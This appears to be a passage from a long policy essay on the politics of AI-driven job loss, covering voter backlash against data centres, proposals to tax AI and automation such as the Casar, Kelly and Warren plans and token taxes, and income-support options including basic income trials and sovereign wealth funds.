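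How people react politically to losing work also depends on what they blame. A worker can meet an immigrant or read about a factory moving to China, but software that makes a job unnecessary is harder to see and to be angry with. In three survey experiments reported in "No Rage Against the Machines" (2022), Baobao Zhang told American workers about the effects of automation. They came to see automation as a greater threat to jobs, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade did not change.

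Stanig told PsyPost that the decline of trade unions may partly explain this, though the team was still collecting the data to test it. Unions once helped workers see a lost job as a dispute with an employer and linked them to a party of the left. Without unions, workers may hear about why jobs disappear mainly from politicians who blame foreigners. People who are dissatisfied with their government also have little reason to believe it would pay them reliably.

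Supporting the radical right doesn't always mean opposing redistribution, since some of these parties defend pensions and benefits for citizens while trying to exclude immigrants. Voters can also prefer to stop the technology. Aina Gallego and colleagues surveyed Spanish workers for "Technological Risk and Policy Preferences" (2022) and found that those worried about new technology were hardly more likely to want compensation, but did favour slowing the technology down. If AI has the same effect, owners could face a campaign against AI before one for a basic income.

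### Data centres on the ballot

Americans have already voted against the data centres that AI needs. On 3 November 2026, localities in ten states held 41 votes on restricting them, by CNBC's count. Voters sided against the data centres in nearly every vote, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

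These votes are weak evidence of anger about jobs. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, and might have voted against an aluminium smelter for the same reasons. Unemployment is still low, so few of them can have lost work to AI. The results do show that voters will act against the owners of AI when they have a visible target and an easy way to stop it. People know where a data centre is, as they knew which barns held threshing machines, and they can block it with a ballot measure without needing a party, a union or a riot.

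The workers most exposed to AI also differ from those whom robots displaced. Robots mostly replaced factory workers, whose jobs were concentrated in certain towns. AI can do the work of programmers, accountants and lawyers, who have more education, are more likely to vote and in many cases have some savings. So far, however, the clearest losses are among workers aged 22 to 25, who vote less than older people. Evidence about workers displaced by robots may therefore not predict which party displaced professionals would support.

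### Protest, extremism or withdrawal

The cases differ in how quickly people lost their income, what support they received, how well organised they were and whom they could blame.

| Who lost income | Speed | Support | Organisation | Whom they blamed | Main reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English farm labourers, 1830 | Rapid after 1810 | Poor relief under strain | Villages, but no strong unions | Farmers with machines | Riots |
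| Marienthal's mill workers | Sudden | Relief that shrank over time | Strong at first, then members left | Nobody nearby | Withdrawal |
| Germany's unemployed | Two to three years | Benefits that the government cut | Unions and left-wing parties | Employers and the government | Communist and Social Democratic votes |
| Germany's self-employed | Two to three years | Very little | Business and farm groups, then the Nazis | The government, reparations and Jews | Nazi votes |
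| Europeans exposed to robots | Gradual | Extensive welfare states | Weaker unions | Immigrants and established parties | Some radical-right votes |

How people react to losing their income doesn't depend only on how fast they lose it. English labourers and Marienthal's mill workers both lost theirs quickly, but only the labourers had a machine nearby to destroy and a farmer they could frighten into giving way. Laid-off office workers would be in a weaker position than the labourers, since software can run in another state or country. They might turn against data centres, executives or politicians, depending on whose explanation they found most convincing.

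Steady income support relieves hardship, and payments that are enough to survive on but not to live well may keep people quiet, as they did in Marienthal. Cutting support that people already receive is more dangerous, because they know what they lost, when they lost it and which government to blame. A country that introduced generous payments after mass job losses and then reduced them might see more unrest than one whose payments had been modest but secure.

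Organisation affects what people do with their anger. Catholic parishes and their welfare programmes helped keep many poor Germans loyal to the Centre Party, and left-wing parties and unions gave the jobless an alternative to the Nazis. Work provides much of this organisation, through unions, colleagues and the power to strike. Marienthal suggests that even a strong political culture can weaken within two years of people losing their work.

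The political danger to owners may therefore be greatest before mass unemployment arrives, while people can still strike and have a position to defend. At that point, many more people would fear losing their jobs than would have lost them. If most of them later became unemployed, they might protest less. But by then, a government they had elected while they still had jobs could have weakened the courts that protect owners' property.

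## Would taxing automation help?

Voters who fear for their jobs can turn on the owners of AI before mass unemployment arrives, and a tax on automation is among the first things politicians have offered them. People want such a tax for at least four reasons:

- to slow the replacement of workers, so that they have time to adjust
- to raise money for people who lose their jobs and for governments that lose taxes on pay
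- to correct a tax code that makes machines cheap compared with workers
- to limit the wealth and power of the companies that own AI

The aims of slowing automation and raising revenue can conflict. A tax high enough to stop employers from automating raises little money, because they no longer buy what it applies to, so a tax that raises a lot has to leave most of the automation in place. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposed an AI tax in The American Prospect that was meant to both slow job losses and fund a jobs programme. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, complain that lawmakers are debating which tax to adopt before deciding what it should achieve.

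### Why economists usually oppose taxing machines

Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees gave the standard argument against taxing automation in 1971. Suppose a bakery can bake the same bread with ten workers, or with two workers and an oven that costs as much as five. The oven leaves the equivalent of three workers free to produce something else. If a tax makes the oven as expensive as nine workers, the bakery does without it. The country then has the same bread and less of everything else, and the government collects nothing. The government would do better to let the bakery use the oven and then tax bread or incomes, because there would be more to divide. Diamond and Mirrlees proved more generally that even a government that cares a great deal about equality should tax what people earn and consume, not the inputs that firms use.

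Their proof assumes a government that can set a separate tax rate for every product and every kind of work, and that leaves firms no untaxed pure profits. Such a government could help call-centre workers by cutting the tax on call-centre pay. Actual income taxes depend mostly on how much people earn, so a call-centre worker and a gardener with the same pay owe about the same. If a government can't help one group directly, a tax on the machines that compete with that group may be the least wasteful substitute. Later economists have disagreed mostly about how large such a tax should be and how long it should last.

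### When slowing automation is worth the cost

In "Should Robots Be Taxed?" (2022), Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles divide workers into those who do routine tasks, which robots can take over, and those who do other tasks, which robots make more productive. In their model, people choose one kind of work when they are young and can't switch later. As robots get cheaper, the pay of existing routine workers falls, and a robot tax limits the fall. But a permanent tax would also lead some young people to choose jobs that robots do better. The best tax therefore drops to zero once today's routine workers have retired.

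This result holds only if young people can enter occupations that are safe from automation. If AI took over those as well, the reason for ending the tax would disappear. Keeping the tax would also become more wasteful, because the gap between what AI costs and what a person needs to live on would keep growing.

In "Robots, Trade, and Luddism" (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimated the best tax on robots by weighing the output lost when firms use fewer robots against the gain from more equal pay. Using American evidence on industrial robots, they put it at 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. The tax is small because one more robot changes the distribution of pay only slightly, and because income tax already does much of the redistribution. They also found that the best tax can fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises, because adding another machine may have little effect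 on the distribution of pay when there are already many. These rates are for industrial robots, which displaced a small part of the workforce. If AI had a much larger effect on pay, the same formula could justify a higher tax.

In "Inefficient Automation" (2022), Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi make a case for slowing automation that doesn't depend on wanting a more equal society. In their model, displaced workers need time to move to new jobs and can't borrow enough to live on in the meantime. Suppose an investment in automation costs these workers $100 in pay this year and raises incomes by $110 next year. At an interest rate of 4%, the investment looks worthwhile. But workers who have to cut back on food or rent might need $120 next year to make up for losing $100 now, so they would be worse off even if they received the whole gain. Firms don't take this into account, so they automate too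 fast.

Unemployment benefits would address the shortage of cash more directly than a tax on automation, so the case for the tax is weaker in countries with good benefits. But in Beraja and Zorzi's model, slowing automation still helps when social insurance is generous. It helps by giving people time to move to other jobs, so it would help much less if there were no other jobs.

### A tax code that already favours machines

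Diamond and Mirrlees's argument also assumes that the tax system starts out neutral between workers and machines. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo argued in "Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?" (2020) that the US system is not neutral. They put the effective tax rate on labour at 25.5% to 33.5%, and the rate on equipment and software at about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts.

Taxing labour more heavily than machinery can make wasteful automation profitable. Suppose a task takes $100 worth of a worker's time or $110 worth of machinery. With a 30% tax on labour and a 5% tax on machines, the worker costs the employer $130 and the machine costs $115.50. The employer buys the machine, even though it uses more resources. If the tax rates were equal, the employer would keep the worker. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculated that the best combination of taxes on labour and capital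 would raise employment by about 4%.

Their conclusion depends on the assumption that investment would not collapse if taxes on capital rose. It also assumes that many displaced workers want a job but end up without one, so keeping them employed is worth more to society than to their employer. Economists who think investment is very sensitive to tax would rather correct the bias by cutting taxes on labour.

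The idea has reached politics. In *Why We Need to Tax AI*, Warren (2026) describes the present system as "a tax penalty for hiring human beings and a tax break for buying equipment". Bill Gates, who had proposed a robot tax in 2017, made a similar complaint in August 2026 and called for taxes on robots and AI tokens. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) adds up the tax breaks behind the AI boom, which include sales tax exemptions, property tax reductions and early deductions for equipment costs. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

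That total is larger than the lasting gain to the companies, because early deductions delay tax rather than cancel it. A company that spends $100 million on chips and deducts the full price in the first year saves $21 million in tax at once. Spreading the deduction over five years would save it the same amount more slowly. At an interest rate of 5%, getting the money early is worth about $1.9 million, or 2% of the price of the chips. A worker earning $60,000 and their employer together pay $9,180 in payroll taxes, or 15.3% of the salary. Cutting payroll taxes would therefore probably reduce the bias more than slowing deductions would.

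South Korea's 2017 tax change, which journalists called the world's first robot tax, was a small correction of this kind. Companies could subtract 3% to 7% of their spending on automation equipment from their tax bill, depending on their size. The government cut this credit by up to two percentage points, so a company that bought a robot for $1 million paid at most $20,000 more in tax and still received a subsidy. A change this small is weak evidence about what a real tax on automation would do.

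### When pay no longer funds the government

About three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). Payroll taxes bring in about 36% of revenue and individual income taxes about 49%, and only a fifth of the income tax falls on business and investment income. Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* puts labour's share at 84%, but it counts all income tax as a tax on workers. In the United Kingdom, which taxes consumption heavily, income tax and national insurance make up 42% of revenue.

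Revenue falls when income moves from pay to profits, because governments tax profits more lightly. Suppose the US government collects $75 of every $100 from labour and $25 from capital, and its tax rates stay the same. If labour's share of income drops from 60% to 50%, labour brings in $62.50 and capital $31.25, a total of $93.75. If labour's share drops to 5%, the total is about $66. To restore the lost revenue, output would have to grow by 7% in the first case and 52% in the second. Growth on that scale is possible if AI is as productive as its makers hope, but the government would also need more money than before to support people without work.

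Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying more on consumption taxes. People are taxed when they spend, whether their money comes from pay, dividends or share sales, and firms aren't discouraged from buying machines. So governments may tax AI that consumers use but should exempt AI that businesses use to make something else. Korinek and Lockwood accept a token tax on consumer chatbots and a tax on robot deliveries. They oppose taxing robots themselves or the computers that run AI, and compare doing so to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic, though the company had no say in the analysis.

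A consumption tax would at first raise less money if AI shifted income from workers to owners, which is the situation that worries people who want to tax AI. In the earlier example of a household whose $60,000 salary goes to owners, a 10% consumption tax would collect $5,400 less from the household and only $1,200 more from the owners, who save most of the money. The owners or their heirs may pay later, when they spend the savings, but displaced workers need support immediately. In a slump, a higher consumption tax would also weaken demand unless the government quickly paid the money back to workers.

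Consumption taxes also take a larger share of income from people who spend everything they earn. Korinek and Lockwood reply that governments can tax consumption at progressive rates by taxing what people earn minus what they save. Someone who earns $1 million and saves $700,000 would pay a high rate on the remaining $300,000. They also favour taxing economic rents, which are returns above what it takes to persuade someone to invest, such as income from land, data that nobody can copy, or a monopoly in AI. If the owners of leading AI models earn the large and lasting profits that Wossnig assumes in the simulation described earlier, a tax on rents could collect part of them without reducing investment. But the tax office would have to tell those profits apart from the reward for taking a risk, which is difficult.

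Later on, even a well-designed consumption tax could fail. *The future of tax policy* describes a hypothetical AI that runs its own company and reinvests nearly everything in data centres and power plants. Such a company pays no wages, reports little profit and sells little to people. *Public finance in the age of AI*, the technical paper behind the article, therefore includes a stage in which the government taxes the resources that AI systems accumulate. How much it should take depends on how patient people are, because what AI systems reinvest now could supply more consumption later. Korinek and Lockwood would wait to introduce this tax until AI is far more autonomous, because taxing its capital now would slow growth. But by then people might have lost much of the political leverage they would need to get it passed, a risk that their framework leaves out.

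### The proposals in Washington

The most detailed plan to tax AI use is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Casar introduced in the House of Representatives on 6 August with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, explains how the tax works. Companies that develop large AI models or sell access to them would pay the higher of two amounts each year:

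- 2% of the market value of the tokens they process
- 3% of their revenue from AI services, including certain dealings with related companies

The rates increase when unemployment rises above 5%. In an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, Casar said that a tax on tokens alone would give companies a reason to change what counts as a token. Most companies would pay the 3%, because the token charge is higher only if a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue, for instance because it gives many away.

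All of the money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, whose name echoes that of a 1930s jobs agency, and which would pay states, cities, schools and charities to hire people. The starting rate would raise $3 billion on every $100 billion of AI sales, enough to pay 50,000 people $60,000 each, not counting benefits.

The trigger uses U-4, an unemployment measure that also includes people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none for them. U-4 is better than the official rate, but it leaves out people who retire early or stay at home for other reasons. Unemployment can fall because people leave the workforce, as it did in November 2026, so the job market can weaken without setting off the trigger. An ordinary recession could set it off even if AI caused none of the job losses.

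A supporter quoted in a press release from Casar's office, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), argues that the tax will raise little if AI doesn't replace workers. This isn't quite right, because the tax depends on AI sales. If AI helped people in their jobs and sold well, the tax would raise plenty of money without mass job losses, although the trigger would keep the rate low.

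Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would spread the burden more widely. It would tax digital advertising, AI use as measured by the data it generates, and the "excess profits" of AI companies, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The money would go into an AI Horizon Fund, which would begin with a $30 billion loan from the Treasury. Unemployment benefits would replace at least 75% of lost pay for 26 weeks. In 2025 Kelly also considered charging companies for large-scale use of power, water and land, according to his office's *Kelly Releases AI for America*, but the bill's three taxes don't include that. The tax on excess profits comes closest to what Korinek and Lockwood recommend. However, Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were not yet profitable in October 2026, so at first the revenue from this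 tax would have to come from older and larger technology companies.

Warren's plan, published as an opinion article rather than a bill, combines a tax on the energy that data centres use, a wealth tax, a stronger minimum tax on large corporations, and higher taxes on capital gains. The energy tax would rise with the size of the data centre. A charge of one cent per kilowatt-hour on a centre that draws a gigawatt all year would raise about $88 million, a small sum compared with the tens of billions of dollars such a centre costs to build and equip. At that rate, the wealth and corporate taxes would have to pay for most of the universal healthcare and jobs guarantee that Warren wants.

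Two reviews of the options appeared in October: Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* and Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026), by Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur. Ramzanali, who has also spoken in support of Casar's bill, sorts the options by what they tax and who would pay, without recommending one approach. The last column of the table adds the aim each group seems to serve best.

| What the tax applies to | Options | Who pays | Example | Aim |
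|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 10 | Operators, owners and cloud providers | Electricity tax | Revenue and local costs |
| Chips | 2 | Data centre operators, importers and exporters | Chip tariff | Revenue |
| Data | 3 | AI developers, platforms and data brokers | Data tax | Revenue |
| AI companies and products | 10 | AI companies and business customers | Token tax | Revenue |
| Automation | 4 | Employers | Layoff tax | Slowing displacement |
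| Income, wealth and spending in general | 5 | Businesses, investors, wealthy people and heirs | Wealth tax | Revenue and limits on power |

Only four of the 34 options would charge employers for automating. Most of the others would collect money from a profitable or fast-growing industry. They may be good taxes, but their supporters can't count on them to save jobs.

### What a charge per token would raise

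Mark Cuban, an investor, has suggested charging commercial AI providers less than 50 cents per million tokens. According to *Taxing the Machine*, a Substack post by ranbeer, companies were processing about 1.5 quadrillion tokens a month for business customers in late 2025. At that volume, a charge of 50 cents per million would have raised $750 million a month, or $9 billion a year, if nobody had cut their use. That is less than 0.2% of the more than $5 trillion the federal government collects each year. The $9 billion would replace the full pay of 150,000 people earning $60,000 a year.

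The effect on one job is also small. Suppose the software that replaces an employee earning $60,000 a year uses 10 million tokens every working day, or 2.5 billion a year, and AI costs $5 per million tokens. The table compares Cuban's charge with a 3% tax on the price, both now and after token prices fall 200-fold, about one year's decline by the earlier estimate.

| | At $5 per million tokens | At 2.5 cents per million tokens |
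|---|---|---|
| Cost of the AI for a year | $12,500 | $62.50 |
| Charge of 50 cents per million tokens | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| Tax of 3% on the price | $375 | $1.88 |

Neither tax would save this job, since the employer is choosing between a salary of $60,000 and an AI bill of at most $13,750. The fixed charge is well below the $4,590 the employer pays in payroll tax on the employee.

The newsletter The AI Daily Brief describes a dilemma created by falling prices. A fixed charge eventually far exceeds the price, reaching 20 times the price in the example, while a charge that falls with the price raises almost nothing unless use grows just as fast. The 200-fold decline probably exaggerates the problem, because it is based on models of equal ability, and many customers switch to newer, more expensive ones. Casar's bill avoids an excessive fixed charge by taxing value, but its revenue depends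 on customers' total spending on AI.

A fixed charge would also fall hardest on the wrong uses. An employer who saves a salary by automating a job can easily pay $1,250, while a free tutoring service that is viable only because tokens cost almost nothing might have to close.

### Can a tax office recognise automation?

A tax on automation needs a unit to count. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, asks in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* what counts as one robot, or as one token when companies can divide and rearrange data. Kelly's bill uses 10 kilobytes of data as its unit of computer processing, which Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, considers an odd choice. Ten kilobytes is about four pages of text but a small part of a photograph. The tax on a one-page legal opinion that took an AI hours to produce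 would be almost nothing, while the tax on a short AI-made cartoon could be charged on thousands of units.

Taxing AI revenue avoids having to count tokens, but it still requires deciding which revenue comes from AI. A company that sells accounting software with an AI assistant would have to say how much of the price is for the assistant, and it would have an incentive to understate that share to reduce its tax.

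The closest policy to a strict automation tax would be a charge on employers for each worker they replace. American states already do something similar by charging employers who lay off more people a higher rate of unemployment insurance tax. But an employer can also automate by not filling jobs when people leave, and a new company that uses AI from the start has nobody to lay off. A heavy charge on layoffs would favour such companies over those that employ people. It would also make employers more cautious about hiring.

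### Would AI move abroad?

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, fears that a tax would slow American AI and push it elsewhere. In Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), he says he would rather have decisions about the technology made in the United States than in China.

The risk that a tax will push AI business abroad depends on where the tax applies. A tax on the electricity of American data centres gives companies a reason to build them in other countries. A tax that only American AI companies pay gives their foreign rivals a price advantage, and critics quoted by The AI Daily Brief call it a subsidy for foreign AI. A tax on sales to American customers, wherever the seller is based, gives companies no reason to move. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI’s Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes collecting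 token taxes at the point of sale. European governments already tax digital services this way. Foreign companies that sell to European consumers must charge them value-added tax, and European businesses that buy from abroad report the tax themselves.

Models that anyone can download are harder to tax, because a company can run them on its own computers without buying anything from an AI provider. Under Casar's bill, a company that uses such a model to reduce its workforce costs pays the tax itself. Few companies would volunteer that this was their purpose, and an auditor would have to judge whether a team shrank because of the software or because sales were down.

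### Lost output, and taxes on useful AI

ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) and Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* both oppose taxing the computing power behind AI. Reason Foundation argues that such a tax would slow innovation and reduce productivity gains. Taxing sales between businesses can also tax the same value more than once. If an AI company sells $100 of processing to a software firm, which adds $50 of its own work and charges its customer $150, a 3% tax on both sales collects $7.50, while a tax on the final sale alone would collect $4.50. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt sales to businesses for this reason. The exemption suits a tax meant to raise money, but it would defeat one meant to save jobs, because it would also cover every employer who replaces staff with AI.

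A small tax on automation would reduce output only slightly. If AI does a job for a tenth of the cost, an employer will still use it after a 3% tax. The tax may stop an employer who would save only 1%, but the economy then loses almost nothing. Because a small tax mainly prevents automation that was barely worth doing, it can't prevent most of the displacement that people fear. If AI costs $5,000 a year and a worker costs $60,000, a tax would have to exceed 1,000% of the AI's price to change the employer's decision. Even correcting over-automation in Falk and Tsoukalas's model required a charge as high as the price of the AI.

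Taxes on AI use also don't distinguish between a nurse who dictates notes to an AI and a call centre that replaces its staff with one, since both may use the same number of tokens. Research into a new medicine may use far more without taking anyone's job. Casar's bill excludes some research and non-profit uses, but most AI that helps workers runs inside ordinary businesses. Correcting the bias in the tax code doesn't require sorting good uses from bad ones. An employer who paid less tax on wages would have a reason to keep both the nurse and the call-centre staff, whatever software they used.

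Critics also say it is too early to tax automation. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, warns against designing taxes for outlandish scenarios and prefers reforms that make sense in any case, such as shifting to consumption taxes, improving unemployment insurance and changing the tax treatment of worker training costs. This advice is sensible while there are few job losses to correct, but weaker if change is rapid, because new taxes take years to design, pass and collect. A low tax with a trigger would at least put the forms, definitions and auditors in place before the government needed the money.

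### Limits on the power of AI companies

A tax of a few per cent would do little to limit the power of AI companies. They could pass much of it on to their customers, and the largest could absorb the rest more easily than small rivals. Ramzanali notes that governments have long used taxes to check concentrations of economic and political power. Steep taxes on very large fortunes or profits suit that purpose better than a sales tax. Warren's wealth tax targets such fortunes, and Senator Sanders would go further by taking half of the leading AI companies' shares.

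If governments depended on AI for revenue, the companies could become stronger. Casar said in an interview that the money for jobs would grow as companies used more AI. The people in those jobs and the cities that employed them would then have a reason to oppose anything that reduced AI sales, including safety rules or stricter competition law. A government that raised much of its budget from three or four companies would also find it hard to ignore their demands.

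Some owners may still welcome a tax. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that billionaires should support a good tax policy out of self-interest, because otherwise they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo was willing to pay a 10% tax on the tokens his company uses. But a tax can calm the public only if it pays for something people would miss. At the starting rates in Casar's bill, the tax would fund few jobs, so owners who fear a public backlash would be relying on Congress to let the rate rise when unemployment rises.

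## Could transfers or shared ownership replace lost wages?

At its starting rate, Casar's AI tax would fund 50,000 jobs for every $100 billion of AI sales, but about 163 million Americans have jobs now. Replacing the wages of that many people would take much higher taxes or public ownership of the assets that earn the money in their place. A later government could end some of these payments more easily than others.

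### What it would cost

American employers pay roughly $13 trillion a year in wages and salaries, about 40% of the country's output of $32 trillion. Labour's share of output is larger because it also counts benefits and the earnings of self-employed people. The federal government collects about $5.6 trillion a year in revenue.

A universal basic income of $15,000 a year, slightly below the poverty line for a single person, would cost more than $5 trillion, according to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). That nearly equals all federal spending apart from defence and interest. Paying $38,000 to each of the 342 million US residents would cost $13 trillion, as much as all wages. The table shows how much output would have to grow to fund each payment if existing programmes kept their present budgets and all the extra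 revenue went to the basic income.

| | $15,000 a person | $38,000 a person |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $5.1 trillion | $13 trillion |
| Cost as a share of present output | 16% | 41% |
| Growth needed if the government collects 17.5% of the extra output, as it does of output now | 92% | 232% |
| Growth needed if it collects half of the extra output | 32% | 81% |

Even collecting 17.5% would be hard. In the most disruptive scenario that Dynan and colleagues examine, all the additional income goes to owners and is taxed at an assumed rate of about 15%. AI raises output by 9% after ten years and 35% after thirty. If the smaller basic income kept pace with the rest of the economy, these gains would cover it only towards the end of the thirty years, and only if the government took about half of them.

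But a country can support people without growth if machines produce what workers used to. Suppose free software did all of today's work and output stayed the same. Owners would receive the $13 trillion, and the smaller basic income would take just under 40% of it. The country could afford this, but the government would have to collect the money from people with good lawyers and a lot of political influence.

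Equal payments would replace very different shares of lost wages. The smaller basic income would replace a quarter of a $60,000 salary for a single person who lost their job, but all of it for a couple with two children who had lived on that salary.

If workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20, as in aleximas's example, moving all wages to owners would cut household spending by $9.1 trillion. Taxing owners to fund the smaller basic income would restore at most $3.6 trillion of that. The basic income would not change a firm's incentive to automate, as in Falk and Tsoukalas's model.

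### Insurance for people who lose a job

Unemployment insurance already gets money quickly to people who will spend it. Most American states pay it for up to 26 weeks and cap it at around $500 or $600 a week. That maximum replaces about half the pay of someone earning $60,000. The product manager in the Citrini memo earned $180,000 and would recover about 17% of that.

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* favours repairing this system over creating a special programme for programmers, since nobody knows which jobs AI will eliminate. It accepts that many people don't qualify or can't easily claim. BIEN (2026), a network that campaigns for basic income, points out that AI may first reduce the number of entry-level jobs, and a system that responds to job loss gives nothing to recent graduates who have never been hired.

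Anthropic (2026) proposes monthly payments for people who can't find a first job after a documented search, and for those whose unemployment benefits have run out. It cites research showing that families cut their spending sharply when benefits end. It also suggests that if unemployment lasted for years, payments should gradually become equal, because it would become hard to justify paying former lawyers more than former cashiers. Unemployment insurance would then become close to a basic income for people without work.

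Wage insurance tops up the earnings of people who lose a job and find a new one at lower pay. It would suit a period when AI moves people into worse jobs, but it pays nothing to those who can't find work. An American programme for workers displaced by trade paid those aged 50 and over half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Without a cap, that formula would give someone whose wage fell from $60,000 to $30,000 another $15,000 a year, bringing their income to 75% of their old wage. The programme stopped accepting newly displaced workers in 2022. Research described by Dynan and colleagues found that it increased employment in the short run without noticeably lowering later earnings, but Anthropic notes less encouraging results from Canada and Germany.

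### Most people already live without a job

Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, thinks the search for new policies is unnecessary. Fewer than half of Americans have a job. The rest include children, pensioners, students, carers, and people who are ill or between jobs. Americans already move from work to joblessness more than 60 million times a year. Countries with good welfare states support such people with tax-funded pensions, child allowances, unemployment benefits, healthcare and education. Bruenig would do the same for people displaced by AI, along with more public ownership and targeted taxes on companies if wealth became too concentrated.

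Wages pay for most of the support that people without jobs now receive. Payroll taxes fund most American pensions, and pensioners qualify through their own past earnings. Most children and full-time carers live on the pay of someone in their household, and this support does not appear in any government budget. If that person lost their job, the family would lose its private support just as the government lost tax revenue. The fact that many people already live without jobs therefore shows that governments can deliver money and services, but not that the present system could survive without wages.

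Bruenig's argument can still hold if governments tax owners instead. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* adds that automation would remove one of the main objections to generous benefits, that they discourage people from working. This effect could matter less in a country that needed less work.

Whether such policies last may depend on where the money comes from. Growiec and colleagues expect nearly all income to go to the owners of computers and robots once AI can do everything. They therefore conclude that lasting reductions in inequality would have to come from giving everyone a share of this capital, or from a basic income that is funded by taxes on capital and rises with capital income. A fixed payment of $15,000 would fall from 16% of output per person now to about 5% if output per person tripled. Recipients could buy as much as before, but they would fall far behind owners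 and might be outbid for land and housing.

Voters may also prefer jobs to cash. In a poll that Bruenig cites, 54% of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating well-paid jobs, and only 17% favoured direct income support. Dynan and colleagues report a different survey, in which respondents were told to imagine that machines did almost all paid work. In that case, 39% chose a guaranteed public job and 31% chose a monthly payment to every adult. The questions differed, but the narrower lead for jobs in the second survey suggests that some people object to cash mainly because they expect jobs to exist. Sperling (2026), in *On AI*, argues that basic income accepts permanent joblessness when full employment should be the goal. That is a good objection while full employment is achievable, and public care for children and older people could employ many of those who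 want to work.

### What the cash trials found

OpenResearch, a non-profit that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, helped to fund, ran the largest recent American trial of cash payments. From late 2020, it gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. Another 2,000 people received $50 a month for comparison. In the first results, published in 2024, the $1,000 group's income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's. People in the $1,000 group were also two percentage points less likely to be working or looking for work, and they worked about 1.3 hours less a week.

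Recipients spent about $310 a month more than the comparison group, mostly on food, rent and transport. That is about a third of the $950 difference in payments, far below the 90 cents per dollar in aleximas's example. Some of the rest replaced lost earnings, some went to savings or paying off debts, and surveys miss part of what people buy. Still, the result suggests that cash may support demand less than simple models assume, at least when people know the payments will end.

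The effect on work gets the most attention, but it would matter least in an economy without jobs, where nobody would need people to work more. The trial also reveals little about what would matter there:

- Recipients could look for work, and most had some. Someone with no prospect of a job might spend, save and feel very differently.
- $1,000 a month added to their pay. The Economic Security Project says that pilots rarely pay more than this, which is too little to replace a salary.
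- Donors supplied the money, so nobody in Texas or Illinois paid higher taxes for it.
- A thousand people can't push up rents in two states, but 342 million recipients might push them up everywhere.
- The trial had a fixed budget and end date, so it could not test whether voters and owners would keep paying for decades.

Cash may also fail to replace other things people get from work. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues offered some Rohingya refugees a job and others only money. According to Dynan and colleagues, employment improved psychological wellbeing more than cash alone, and two-thirds of those employed were willing to keep working for a while without pay. Refugees in a camp have few other ways to spend the day, so the effect might be smaller among people with more freedom. But the result fits the apathy in Marienthal, where relief kept people alive but gave them little to do.

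### What Alaska and Norway can pay

Alaska has paid a dividend to nearly every resident since 1982. The state invests part of its oil revenue through a fund and pays out some of the returns. In 2025 the dividend was $1,000 per person. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on total employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people worked less while others found jobs serving customers who had more to spend. In an automated economy, machines would do most of the work created by that extra spending.

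Alaska's dividend is popular, universal and backed by a large fund, but politicians can still cut it in a single budget. The state's constitution protects the money deposited in the fund, not the annual payment. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of that year's dividend, reducing it from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year, ruling that legislators and the governor decide the payment as they do any other spending.

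Norway's fund is much larger, worth about $2.1 trillion at the end of 2025, or roughly $375,000 for each Norwegian. The government aims to spend about 3% of it a year, which comes to around $11,000 a person. Norwegians receive this as public services and lower taxes instead of a dividend. Norway needed enormous oil revenues, a small population and three decades of saving to reach that amount per person.

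An American fund that paid out 3% of its value each year, following Norway's rule, would need about $171 trillion to give everyone $15,000 a year. That is roughly everything American households own today. Starting such a fund would be easier than waiting for it to replace wages, and it would have to grow along with the income that AI shifts to owners.

### Sanders's levy in shares

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026 would create a large fund at once through a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares, according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, Fortune (2026) reports. Companies that also do other business would have to separate it from their AI business, so that the public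 owned half of the AI business.

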